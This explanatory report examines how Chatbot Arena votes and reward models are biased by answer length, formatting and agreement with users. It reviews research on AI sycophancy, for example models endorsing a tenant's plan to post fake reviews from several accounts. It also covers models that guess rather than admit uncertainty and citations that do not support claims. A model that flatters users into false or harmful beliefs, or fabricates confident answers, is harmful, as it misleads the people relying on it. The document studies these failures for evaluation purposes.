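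Surprisingly, slower answers won more often. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some other factor might explain the pattern. One possibility is that the slower answers were better. Models with extended thinking take time to work through a problem before they answer, and in Scale AI's data the Claude models with this feature beat the versions without it on harder prompts. If the delay comes from useful work, correcting for loading time understates the slower model's quality. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh.

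### What the correction can get wrong

The same problem affects length. Li and colleagues give the example of a question that requires reasoning, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be correct. If voters choose it because it is correct, the regression still attributes part of their preference to length.

Estimating a strength for every model helps somewhat, because the regression then estimates the effect of length largely by comparing long and short answers from the same model. But a model's long answers may also be better than its short ones. In the example above, V may have won more often with long answers because they were more complete, in which case the corrected ranking would be unfair to V.

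Ordinary votes cannot show how much length or formatting itself affects voters' choices, because nobody assigned either at random. In a randomized trial, researchers could show one group of voters an answer with bold text and headings, and another group the same words without them. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run such trials. Length would be harder to test, because adding words usually changes the content.

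Zilinskas and colleagues tested indirectly whether style is only a distraction. If it were, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to the results of independent benchmarks. They found no evidence that the corrected rankings measured capability any better. This weakens the case for treating the corrected ranking as the true one, though it doesn't prove that style is a form of quality, since benchmarks leave out much of what users want. The researchers recommend publishing the corrected and uncorrected rankings side by side.

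A correction also doesn't remove the effects of style features that nobody listed. On Compar:IA, varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than bold text or length was. An increase of one standard deviation in variety, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, went with 17% higher odds of winning, even after the researchers accounted for everything else they measured. Arena's original list of four features didn't include vocabulary variety. It also left out tone, which later proved to matter too.

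Developers can get around the correction by changing a trait it doesn't cover. Once Arena corrects for length, a developer gains little by making a model wordier, but could still gain by making it more cheerful. If Arena then corrected for cheerfulness, the developer could move on to another trait. Each added correction also increases the risk of discounting a trait that users have good reason to value, such as patience with a beginner.

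The individual coefficients also need some caution, because features that usually occur together are hard to tell apart. On Compar:IA, lists seemed to raise the odds of winning by 17% when analyzed alone, by 7% alongside other formatting, and by an insignificant 2% once the analysis included length and language. A developer or buyer therefore can't conclude from these coefficients how many votes a bulleted list adds.

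### Length bias in reward models

Style control changes a model's leaderboard score but not its answers, which depend on its training. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers just for their length, the chat model learns to write long answers.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard reward-model benchmark. They used school mathematics problems because their answers can be made much longer and stay correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a short correct answer (171 words) and a long correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the short and long correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

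None of the five reward models passed. An older one gave long correct answers an advantage, as expected. Several newer ones penalized long answers so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Outside researchers can inspect these five models, but the ones that the largest labs use privately may behave differently.

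Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the reward models themselves. Before a reward model rates an answer, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for long and short correct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then subtracted the part of each answer's list that pointed in that direction. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

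The repair lowered the reward models' general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% on average. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

A similar subtraction reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the subtraction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A buyer may want a model to admit doubt, but training it with a reward model that has this bias would discourage that.

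The method did not work for everything. All five reward models gave somewhat higher or lower rewards to text that resembled the writing of particular AI models, and the researchers consider this effect too closely tied to content to simply subtract. They had the same difficulty with agreement with the user, because reducing it when users were wrong also reduced it when users were right.

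## Whether voters reward agreement and flattery

Agreement with the user is hard to interpret in votes, just as Fein and colleagues found it to be in reward models. Voters who choose the more agreeable of two answers may be rewarding flattery, or the other answer may have wrongly contradicted them. To tell which, researchers have to judge whether the user's claim was correct as well as how the model replied.

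### When agreement is warranted

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when the model should correct or disagree with them. If a tenant writes that a landlord must account for money taken from a deposit, he is right in many places, and a model that agrees is accurate. If he adds that he can therefore stop paying rent, a model that agrees could get him evicted.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measure this distinction with an AI grader in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The grader picks out each claim the user makes and labels it, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then scores the reply's agreeability from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), regardless of whether the user is right. It also flags inappropriate agreement, when a reply fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and inappropriate pushback,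 when a reply strongly challenges a valid claim.

One of their examples is a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold for six months while the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The tenant plans to use several accounts to wreck the landlord's ratings. The sycophantic reply sympathizes, adds that other renters should know, and doesn't object to the plan. The better reply also sympathizes, but explains that reviews from several accounts are fake, and suggests one honest review and a report to the housing authorities. Because both replies are equally warm, measuring tone alone would not distinguish them.

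In tests on 398 examples, the grader matched the human verdict about 92% of the time.

### The evidence from 2023

Flattery became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The best-known evidence that human raters encourage flattery comes from an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated the effect of each feature on the crowdworkers' choices, with the other features held constant.

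Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers. The regression estimated only the average effect of matching the user's beliefs, so it couldn't show whether raters still liked agreement when the user was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly using 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. These raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. Their errors therefore show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, which is a different problem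 from people liking answers that agree with them. Both problems may affect votes on Chatbot Arena, because a voter may hold the mistaken belief.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 did worse, scoring the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Adding an explanation helped a lot, but on the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

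### What Chatbot Arena votes reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues went back to HH-RLHF and added votes from Chatbot Arena and the Community Alignment dataset, which some of the same researchers had helped build at Meta. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of the three and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one. The margin is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share.

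| Collection | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (percentage points) | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

In about half of the Chatbot Arena battles, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. If agreement caused those wins, a model that was always the more agreeable one in these battles would gain about 30 points over an otherwise equal rival, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. But the 59% isn't adjusted for answer length or model strength, so agreement may explain only part of the margin.

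Some of voters' preference for agreement is reasonable, because they punished needless contradiction much more heavily than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. In the 8.5% of battles where exactly one answer strongly challenged a valid claim, that answer lost 74% of the time. In the roughly 20% where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, that answer won 55% of the time.

The results are more worrying for conversations about moral or interpersonal matters, where a user is most likely to want support against someone else, such as a partner, a boss or a landlord. When the user made an invalid claim in such a conversation, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 14.2 points for valid factual claims.

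The exact size of that margin is uncertain, because the researchers list results for any group with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for a group of 100 would be about 13 percentage points. The agreeability score also rises when a model corrects the user more gently. If two replies both reject the tenant's plan for fake reviews and voters choose the gentler one, they add to the margin without rewarding sycophancy. This may be one reason the margin for inappropriate agreement was only 2 percentage points across all Chatbot Arena battles.

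The margin for agreeability on Chatbot Arena also grew with the harm a mistaken reply could do, from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only imagining themselves as the user, which may have made bad news easier to accept. A person with a real problem may want reassurance most when the problem is serious. But these figures combine valid and invalid claims, so some of the increase on Chatbot Arena could come from users who were right and had good reason to resent a model that doubted them.

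The user's attitude also made a difference. When Chatbot Arena users made a valid claim, they preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 21.8 percentage points if they seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and by 13.4 if they invited it. When users who invited disagreement made an invalid claim, they preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 3.5 points. It would take about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish a margin that small from zero, so it is safer to conclude that these users showed no clear preference for agreement.

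These figures depend on an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other graders, and pairs of graders agreed on which answer was more validating only 54% to 61% of the time. The margin was still positive with all three graders in every collection, and ranged from 8.6 to 10.2 percentage points for Chatbot Arena. Random grading errors tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so the true margin could be somewhat larger.

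### Why Community Alignment raters chose differently

In Community Alignment, agreeing with the user made almost no difference to whether an answer won. When two answers differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won only about 52% of the time. For invalid claims in moral or interpersonal conversations, the more agreeable answer's margin was −2.3 percentage points, compared with +23.4 on Chatbot Arena.

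Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena put their raters in different roles. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment to study how values differ (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They paid 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to rely only on their own opinion and rank answers by how well these fitted their "personal preferences, values, and interests". Chatbot Arena raters are just asked which answer is better.

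This instruction could lead raters to vote against flattery, although it may sound like an invitation to reward it. The researchers had an AI model generate some of the opening prompts, so raters were often judging a reply to a claim they had not made. A rater who believes that fake reviews are wrong, and who follows the instruction, will choose the reply that says so. The tenant who wants revenge might choose the other reply. Both are voting for the answer they agree with, but only the tenant's vote rewards a model for siding with the user.

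Other differences between the projects could explain the result. In Community Alignment, a single model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the answers, while the two answers on Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. For most answers, the model was instructed to represent diverse values, so the answers may have differed more in outlook than in how far they sided with the user. Community Alignment's raters also took attention tests and often had to justify their choice in writing, and the project removed more than 350 people for poor work. Having to give a reason may make it harder to choose an answer just because it is pleasant.

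Language doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 percentage points. But that average combines some larger differences. Raters in the United States favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false, but favored the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves.

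Researchers could test how much the instructions matter by showing the same pairs of answers to people given different instructions, and having some of them judge replies to their own prompts. Comparing existing collections can't settle this, because their raters, prompts and models all differ.

### Ratings after a conversation

Battles are mostly short, so they are little evidence of how people feel after talking to a sycophantic model for longer. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. They did this four times, once on any topic, once on their values, once on something controversial and once on their emotional wellbeing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the models' replies for sycophancy and three other traits.

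More sycophantic models did better. Each unit of sycophancy in the regression went with 18% higher odds of being ranked first (an odds ratio of 1.18). Among four otherwise equal models, a one-unit increase would raise one model's chance of ranking first from 25% to about 28%. The odds ratio for specificity (concrete, tailored content instead of platitudes) was 1.33. All these estimates hold length constant. Participants seemed to like flattery, but liked useful detail more. They also slightly favored models that took a clear position, with an odds ratio of 1.07.

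These ratios are only associations. Nobody randomly assigned models to be more or less sycophantic, so people may have preferred the sycophantic replies for some other quality. Three of the four conversation topics were personal or controversial, and agreement probably matters less to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Other researchers have varied flattery deliberately. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, they found that AI models endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, even when the behavior was unethical, and that users could prefer and trust the flattering advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report that people who received flattering advice in the same study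 also became less willing to repair the conflict than people advised by a model instructed not to flatter.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews further evidence that people trust sycophantic models more and consider them less biased. Users who don't notice that a model is taking their side have no reason to rate it lower for doing so, and they might even rate it higher for seeming objective.

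### A more flattering chatbot that people did not prefer

Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for extra flattery. Their 1,510 participants, all in the United States, each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, and how much tax somebody owed. For each decision, participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then randomly received no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

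Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. All three differences are tiny. For comparison, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

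The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, so this doesn't show that people dislike flattery. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. They found no upward trend since 2024, and suggest that developers may already have settled near the level of agreement that users like best.

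Users also gave the more sycophantic chatbot almost the same ratings as the ordinary one, even though it affected their decisions very differently. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected participants to move further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the effect shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

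### Which results conflict

The results for Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment disagree most sharply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same grader and measure for both, but the margins for invalid claims in moral conversations had opposite signs. Raters in one collection must have rewarded something that raters in the other did not. Whatever the explanation, the Chatbot Arena result is the relevant one for a buyer reading the leaderboard.

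Kirk and colleagues also seem to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, since both asked people to judge a chatbot after talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann have stronger causal evidence because they randomly assigned the level of sycophancy. But their participants were making small decisions about money or hypothetical policies, and people rarely take something like a tax estimate personally. Kirk and colleagues' participants were often discussing their own values or feelings. Both results would also make sense if people like support only up to a point. A cold model would then gain votes by becoming warm, but no more by becoming effusive.

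The same reasoning reconciles Conlon and Schwardmann's findings with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering model with one made to withhold flattery. The two experiments tested different levels of flattery, so people could prefer a flattering adviser to a blunt one and still not want more flattery than ChatGPT already gives them.

A model can rank highly without being sycophantic. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed inappropriately in about 0.2% of cases, and it ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena in November 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 48%, and it had led the uncorrected SEAL Showdown ranking a year earlier. These rates overstate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because every message was designed to cause it. But a buyer could not have guessed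 such a large difference between the two models from their high ranks.

### Where models learn to agree

If people reward agreement, training on their preferences should make models more sycophantic. Many researchers have assumed that this is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) whose developers have published a version from each stage of training.

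They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology. ELEPHANT measures how often a model protects the user's self-image when giving advice, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise. The table shows the three models' average score after each stage. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

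| Benchmark | After pre-training | After fine-tuning on example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Perez and colleagues | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| ELEPHANT | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy on ELEPHANT and the opinion benchmark came from fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference training. On SycEval, the models were most sycophantic straight after pre-training and improved later. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In all nine, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

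OLMo 3's score on the opinion benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after its final training stage. This increase is hard to attribute to human approval, because in that stage the developer rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training text matter more than users' preferences. That shifts responsibility toward developers, since users do not choose the example answers. The evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and from preference data that may not resemble Chatbot Arena votes or thumbs-up feedback. Preferences could also have an indirect influence if a developer takes its example answers from an older chat model or keeps the ones that people liked, because the new model can then pick up the effect of earlier votes during fine-tuning.

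Kirk and colleagues found that preference training can make a model more sycophantic. They took a version of Llama that Meta had already trained as an assistant and trained it further on ratings from their project's original participants. Its sycophancy score rose by 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 10, and participants preferred it to the version before this training. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues had already found that some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 were present before the final preference training stage and that some increased during it.

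These findings are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because voters can mildly prefer agreement even if most of a model's sycophancy comes from other parts of its training. A developer that stopped using votes altogether could therefore still end up with a sycophantic model.

In two further experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found sources of sycophancy that don't involve voters. In one, they trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 appealing values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write grading instructions for each. None of the instructions mentioned sycophancy, but the supportiveness instructions required the judge to penalize replies that challenged the user's position. Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared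 with 36.9% for models trained to avoid them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so badly written instructions can increase inappropriate agreement but may not usually do so.

The other experiment tested personalization. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and easier to read than the scattered notes a real product might keep. Still, a company that gives its chatbot a memory of each customer may get a more sycophantic model than the one people voted on without that memory.

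### Why style control cannot remove the effect

Arena could add agreement to style control as a fifth feature, using a score for how far each answer sides with the user. But the regression would estimate one coefficient for all agreement, whether or not it was warranted.

Correcting a leaderboard for agreement, whether or not the user is right, would remove deserved votes along with undeserved ones. Suppose a sensible model agrees with users when they are right and corrects them when they are wrong, a flatterer always agrees, and a contrarian always objects. The correction would rightly remove some votes that the flatterer wins against the sensible model when users are wrong. But it would also remove votes that the sensible model wins against the contrarian when users are right. On Chatbot Arena, answers that strongly challenged a valid claim lost about three-quarters of their battles against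 answers that did not, and the correction would cancel part of that deserved penalty.

The sentiment control that Arena tested in 2025 corrects for a cheerful tone, not for agreement with the user. A model can cheerfully reject the tenant's plan for fake reviews or approve it in sober legal prose. Ordinary style control, which adjusts for length, may remove a little of the effect of agreement, since Kirk and colleagues found that sycophantic replies tended to be longer.

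To correct only for unwarranted agreement, Arena would have to decide whether the user was right in every battle. Checking a claim about deposits requires knowledge of tenancy law, whereas a simple program can count bold words. An AI grader can attempt the check, but the result depends on the grader. On the same 28,402 responses, Gemini 3 Flash Preview flagged 42% for inappropriate agreement and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%. Arena would also have to use a grader from one of the companies it ranks or build its own.

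Many claims have no correct label. People disagree about whether remote work is more productive, and a grader can't check whether a user's boss shouted at them that morning.

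## Errors and rare faults that votes do not register

Voters can only judge what they notice, and few tenants would notice if a letter a model wrote for them cited an invented court case. A model can therefore have serious faults without losing votes for them. Other faults are so rare that the lost votes barely change its Arena score, and some arise in situations where nobody votes.

### How often voters agree with experts

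Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared voters with more careful judges. They drew 160 random battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the same answers. These experts did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
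|---|---|---|
| Agreement between voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement between voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement between the two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate according to expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Overall, voters agreed with experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues put this gap at 5 to 10 percentage points and attribute most of it to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no single right answer. The voters did well given that they had not been asked to check anything. In the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo, expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with expert 1.

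Voters and experts all preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B by a wide margin, so a crowd can recognize a much better model without looking anything up. But the experts' preference was stronger, equivalent under the Arena formula to a lead of 330 to 370 points, compared with about 250 for the voters. The errors that voters missed seem to have made the weaker model look better than it was.

The missed errors did not change the winner of such a lopsided contest, but they could when two models are only a few points apart and the less accurate one writes more attractively. The leading models of 2026 are that close, and their mistakes are probably harder to spot than Llama-2-13B's.

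### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations help voters check an answer only if voters open them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. They opened a section of Chatbot Arena for these models in March 2025 and collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

Answers with more citations tended to win. To test whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the claims, the researchers had an AI model split the answers in about 800 conversations into separate claims. For each cited claim, the model checked whether the web page supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The researchers then added the counts for these three categories to the Bradley–Terry regression, much as Arena does with length and bold text in style control.

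Voters rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes. The 800 conversations may have contained too few contradictions to show a penalty, but there was no sign that voters noticed them.

Some of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a neighboring topic, and others accompanied a conclusion that went slightly beyond the source, so the claims they were attached to were not all false. The study also shows only an association. A model that researches a question thoroughly may collect more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the thoroughness. Still, answers to requests for recommendations contained 6.9 citations on average, and few people will read seven web pages before voting.

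Voters did seem to respond to which sites an answer cited. They favored answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found plausible reasons why voters chose Wikipedia less. Its articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone had asked about recent news.

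The researchers also had three experts judge 100 of the battles. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random voting. Agreement was higher in the 2024 paper, but the models in Search Arena were much closer in quality than GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, so the lower figure doesn't show that voters had become careless.

### What voters notice about facts

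Voters do notice when a model lacks information they need. Miroyan and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search against models that could search. It won 90 battles, lost 126 and tied 99, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

They also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the ordinary text battles, where users don't expect a model to look things up. They hid the citations to keep them from influencing votes. The two versions did about equally well over 544 battles, but voters preferred the searching version when they had asked for a fact. Its answers typically contained more precise figures, dates and names.

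Voters' preference for precise answers is helpful as long as the figures are right. But an invented date looks just as precise as a real one, so voters could reward a model for making one up.

### Models that guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software to measure which a model does, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions aren't multiple choice, so a model can't score by picking an option at random.

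Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly. If a model fails to answer ten questions correctly and its rate is 60%, it answered six of them wrongly and declined or partly answered the other four.

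In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the test was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares these rates with scores from Arena's text ranking for 16–22 November, as IT之家 reported it.

| Model | Arena score | Guessing rate |
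|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ±5 | about 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the top ten | 59% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 can be calculated from two others that Artificial Analysis publishes. The model answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share on the test's page, and its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 10%. Wrong answers thus made up about 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

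The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 would give a user nine more right answers than Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. A quiz player might choose Claude, but Carbon would usually be better for someone writing to a court.

A buyer could not infer this difference in guessing rates from the Arena scores. Claude Fable 5.1 is 17 points behind Argon, so it should win almost 48% of their battles, although its guessing rate is about 17 times Argon's. The two Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, are tied on votes, but Carbon's guessing rate is nearly three times Argon's.

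Four models are too few to establish that voters punish guessing, and these four also differ in tone, formatting and much else. The two at the top of the ranking do guess the least, which is consistent with that explanation. OpenAI's position would fit too. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, noted in early November that OpenAI's models did better on standardized tests than in human preferences. However, GPT-6.2 Astra may have been too new to have a text score.

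In most battles, voters probably have little chance to punish a guess. The rate covers only questions that a model can't answer correctly, and someone who asks for a poem or a polite letter seldom runs into one. When a battle depends on an obscure fact, the voter often doesn't know the answer either. If one model gives a date confidently and the other expresses uncertainty, a voter who doesn't look up the date may well find the confident answer more useful.

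A model's guessing rate can also change greatly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor. The 51% is not comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

### Faults too rare to change a score

Even a fault that every voter recognizes may have no visible effect on a score. The following example is an illustration with invented models.

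Suppose two models are equally good, except that one fails badly in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, for instance by giving a tenant the wrong deadline for a court claim. Even if every voter who sees this failure votes against the model, it still wins half of the other 999 battles. Its win rate is therefore 0.999 × 50%, or 49.95%, which puts it 0.35 points behind the other model on the Arena scale.

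Claude Fable 5, the leader in early September, had a score based on 27,189 votes, with a margin of error of ±5 points, according to IT之家. A loss of 0.35 points would be too small to detect within that margin. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

| How often the model fails | Win rate | Points lost | Failures in 27,189 battles | Votes for an even chance of detecting the loss |
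|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 35 | 2,719 | 380 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | 3.5 | 272 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95% | 0.35 | 27 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.995% | 0.035 | 3 | 380 million |

A model that failed badly in 1 of every 100 conversations would lose only 3.5 points on Arena's text leaderboard, less than the margin of error on the leader's score. Each time a failure becomes ten times rarer, detecting it takes a hundred times as many votes. The November leaderboard used 9.2 million votes across 427 models.

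Crowds are bad at detecting rare failures partly because a vote against a ruinously wrong deadline counts as much as a vote against a clumsy opening sentence. If a model gave a wrong deadline in one of every 1,000 battles, about 27 people would see the error over 27,189 battles. The model would have lost about half of those battles anyway, so the error would reduce its wins by about 14, while chance alone can easily add or remove 160. Someone who read the 27 conversations might recognize the problem within minutes, but the score combines them with more than 27,000 others.

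Assuming that every voter notices the failure probably overstates the loss. If only half of them notice and the rest vote as usual, the loss shrinks to about 0.17 points, and if nobody notices, it is zero. If voters like the fault, the score rises. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, answers that agreed inappropriately won 55% of their battles against answers that didn't. At that win rate, a model that agreed inappropriately in 1 of every 1,000 conversations would gain about 0.03 points.

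A ranking also can't reveal a fault that all the models have, because neither model in a battle gains on the other.

A failure that occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations may still be frequent for a buyer. A company whose customer service handles 10,000 conversations a month would have ten of them in that time. The failures may also be concentrated in the one subject the buyer cares about. Suppose 1 in 200 prompts on Chatbot Arena concerns tenancy law, and the model gives bad advice in response to a fifth of them. That is 1 failure in 1,000 across the whole site, but a tenants' advice center would see it in about one in five conversations.

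Chiang and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which contained only about 1% of the prompts. A model could therefore fail in every conversation on that topic and lose only 3.5 rating points if it matched its rivals on everything else.

### Who votes, and on what prompts

The leaderboard's variety of topics is a strength, because no developer can prepare for just a few kinds of question. The prompts range from poetry and travel plans to medical questions and programs that run several tasks at once. Models differ much more on some topics than on others. In a small test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of requests for movie recommendations.

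The voters are less varied. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. They may be better than most people at spotting a weak answer about code, but no better at spotting one about tenancy law. Most conversations were in English. Chinese was next at 5%, and no other language reached 2%.

Most conversations ended after one turn. The average prompt was 95 tokens long, and the average answer was 269 tokens (about 200 words). Search Arena's conversations were also short, with only 22% going beyond one turn. Its users came from 136 countries and wrote 58% of their prompts in English.

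The detailed figures for text battles date from January 2024. Arena's crowd is now far larger and includes people who came for an ordinary chat, so today's voters are probably less specialized. A larger, more typical crowd makes the average more representative, but these voters still judge answers they can read on a screen in a few minutes.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, rather than how well it performs in long and consequential tasks. They are right that battles include few long tasks, but they underrate the voters, who agreed with fact-checking experts about three-quarters of the time and noticed when a model needed web search and didn't have it. Landgrebe and Smith also rely mainly on evidence about how developers test and select models for the leaderboard,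 which shows little about how well voters judge the answers.

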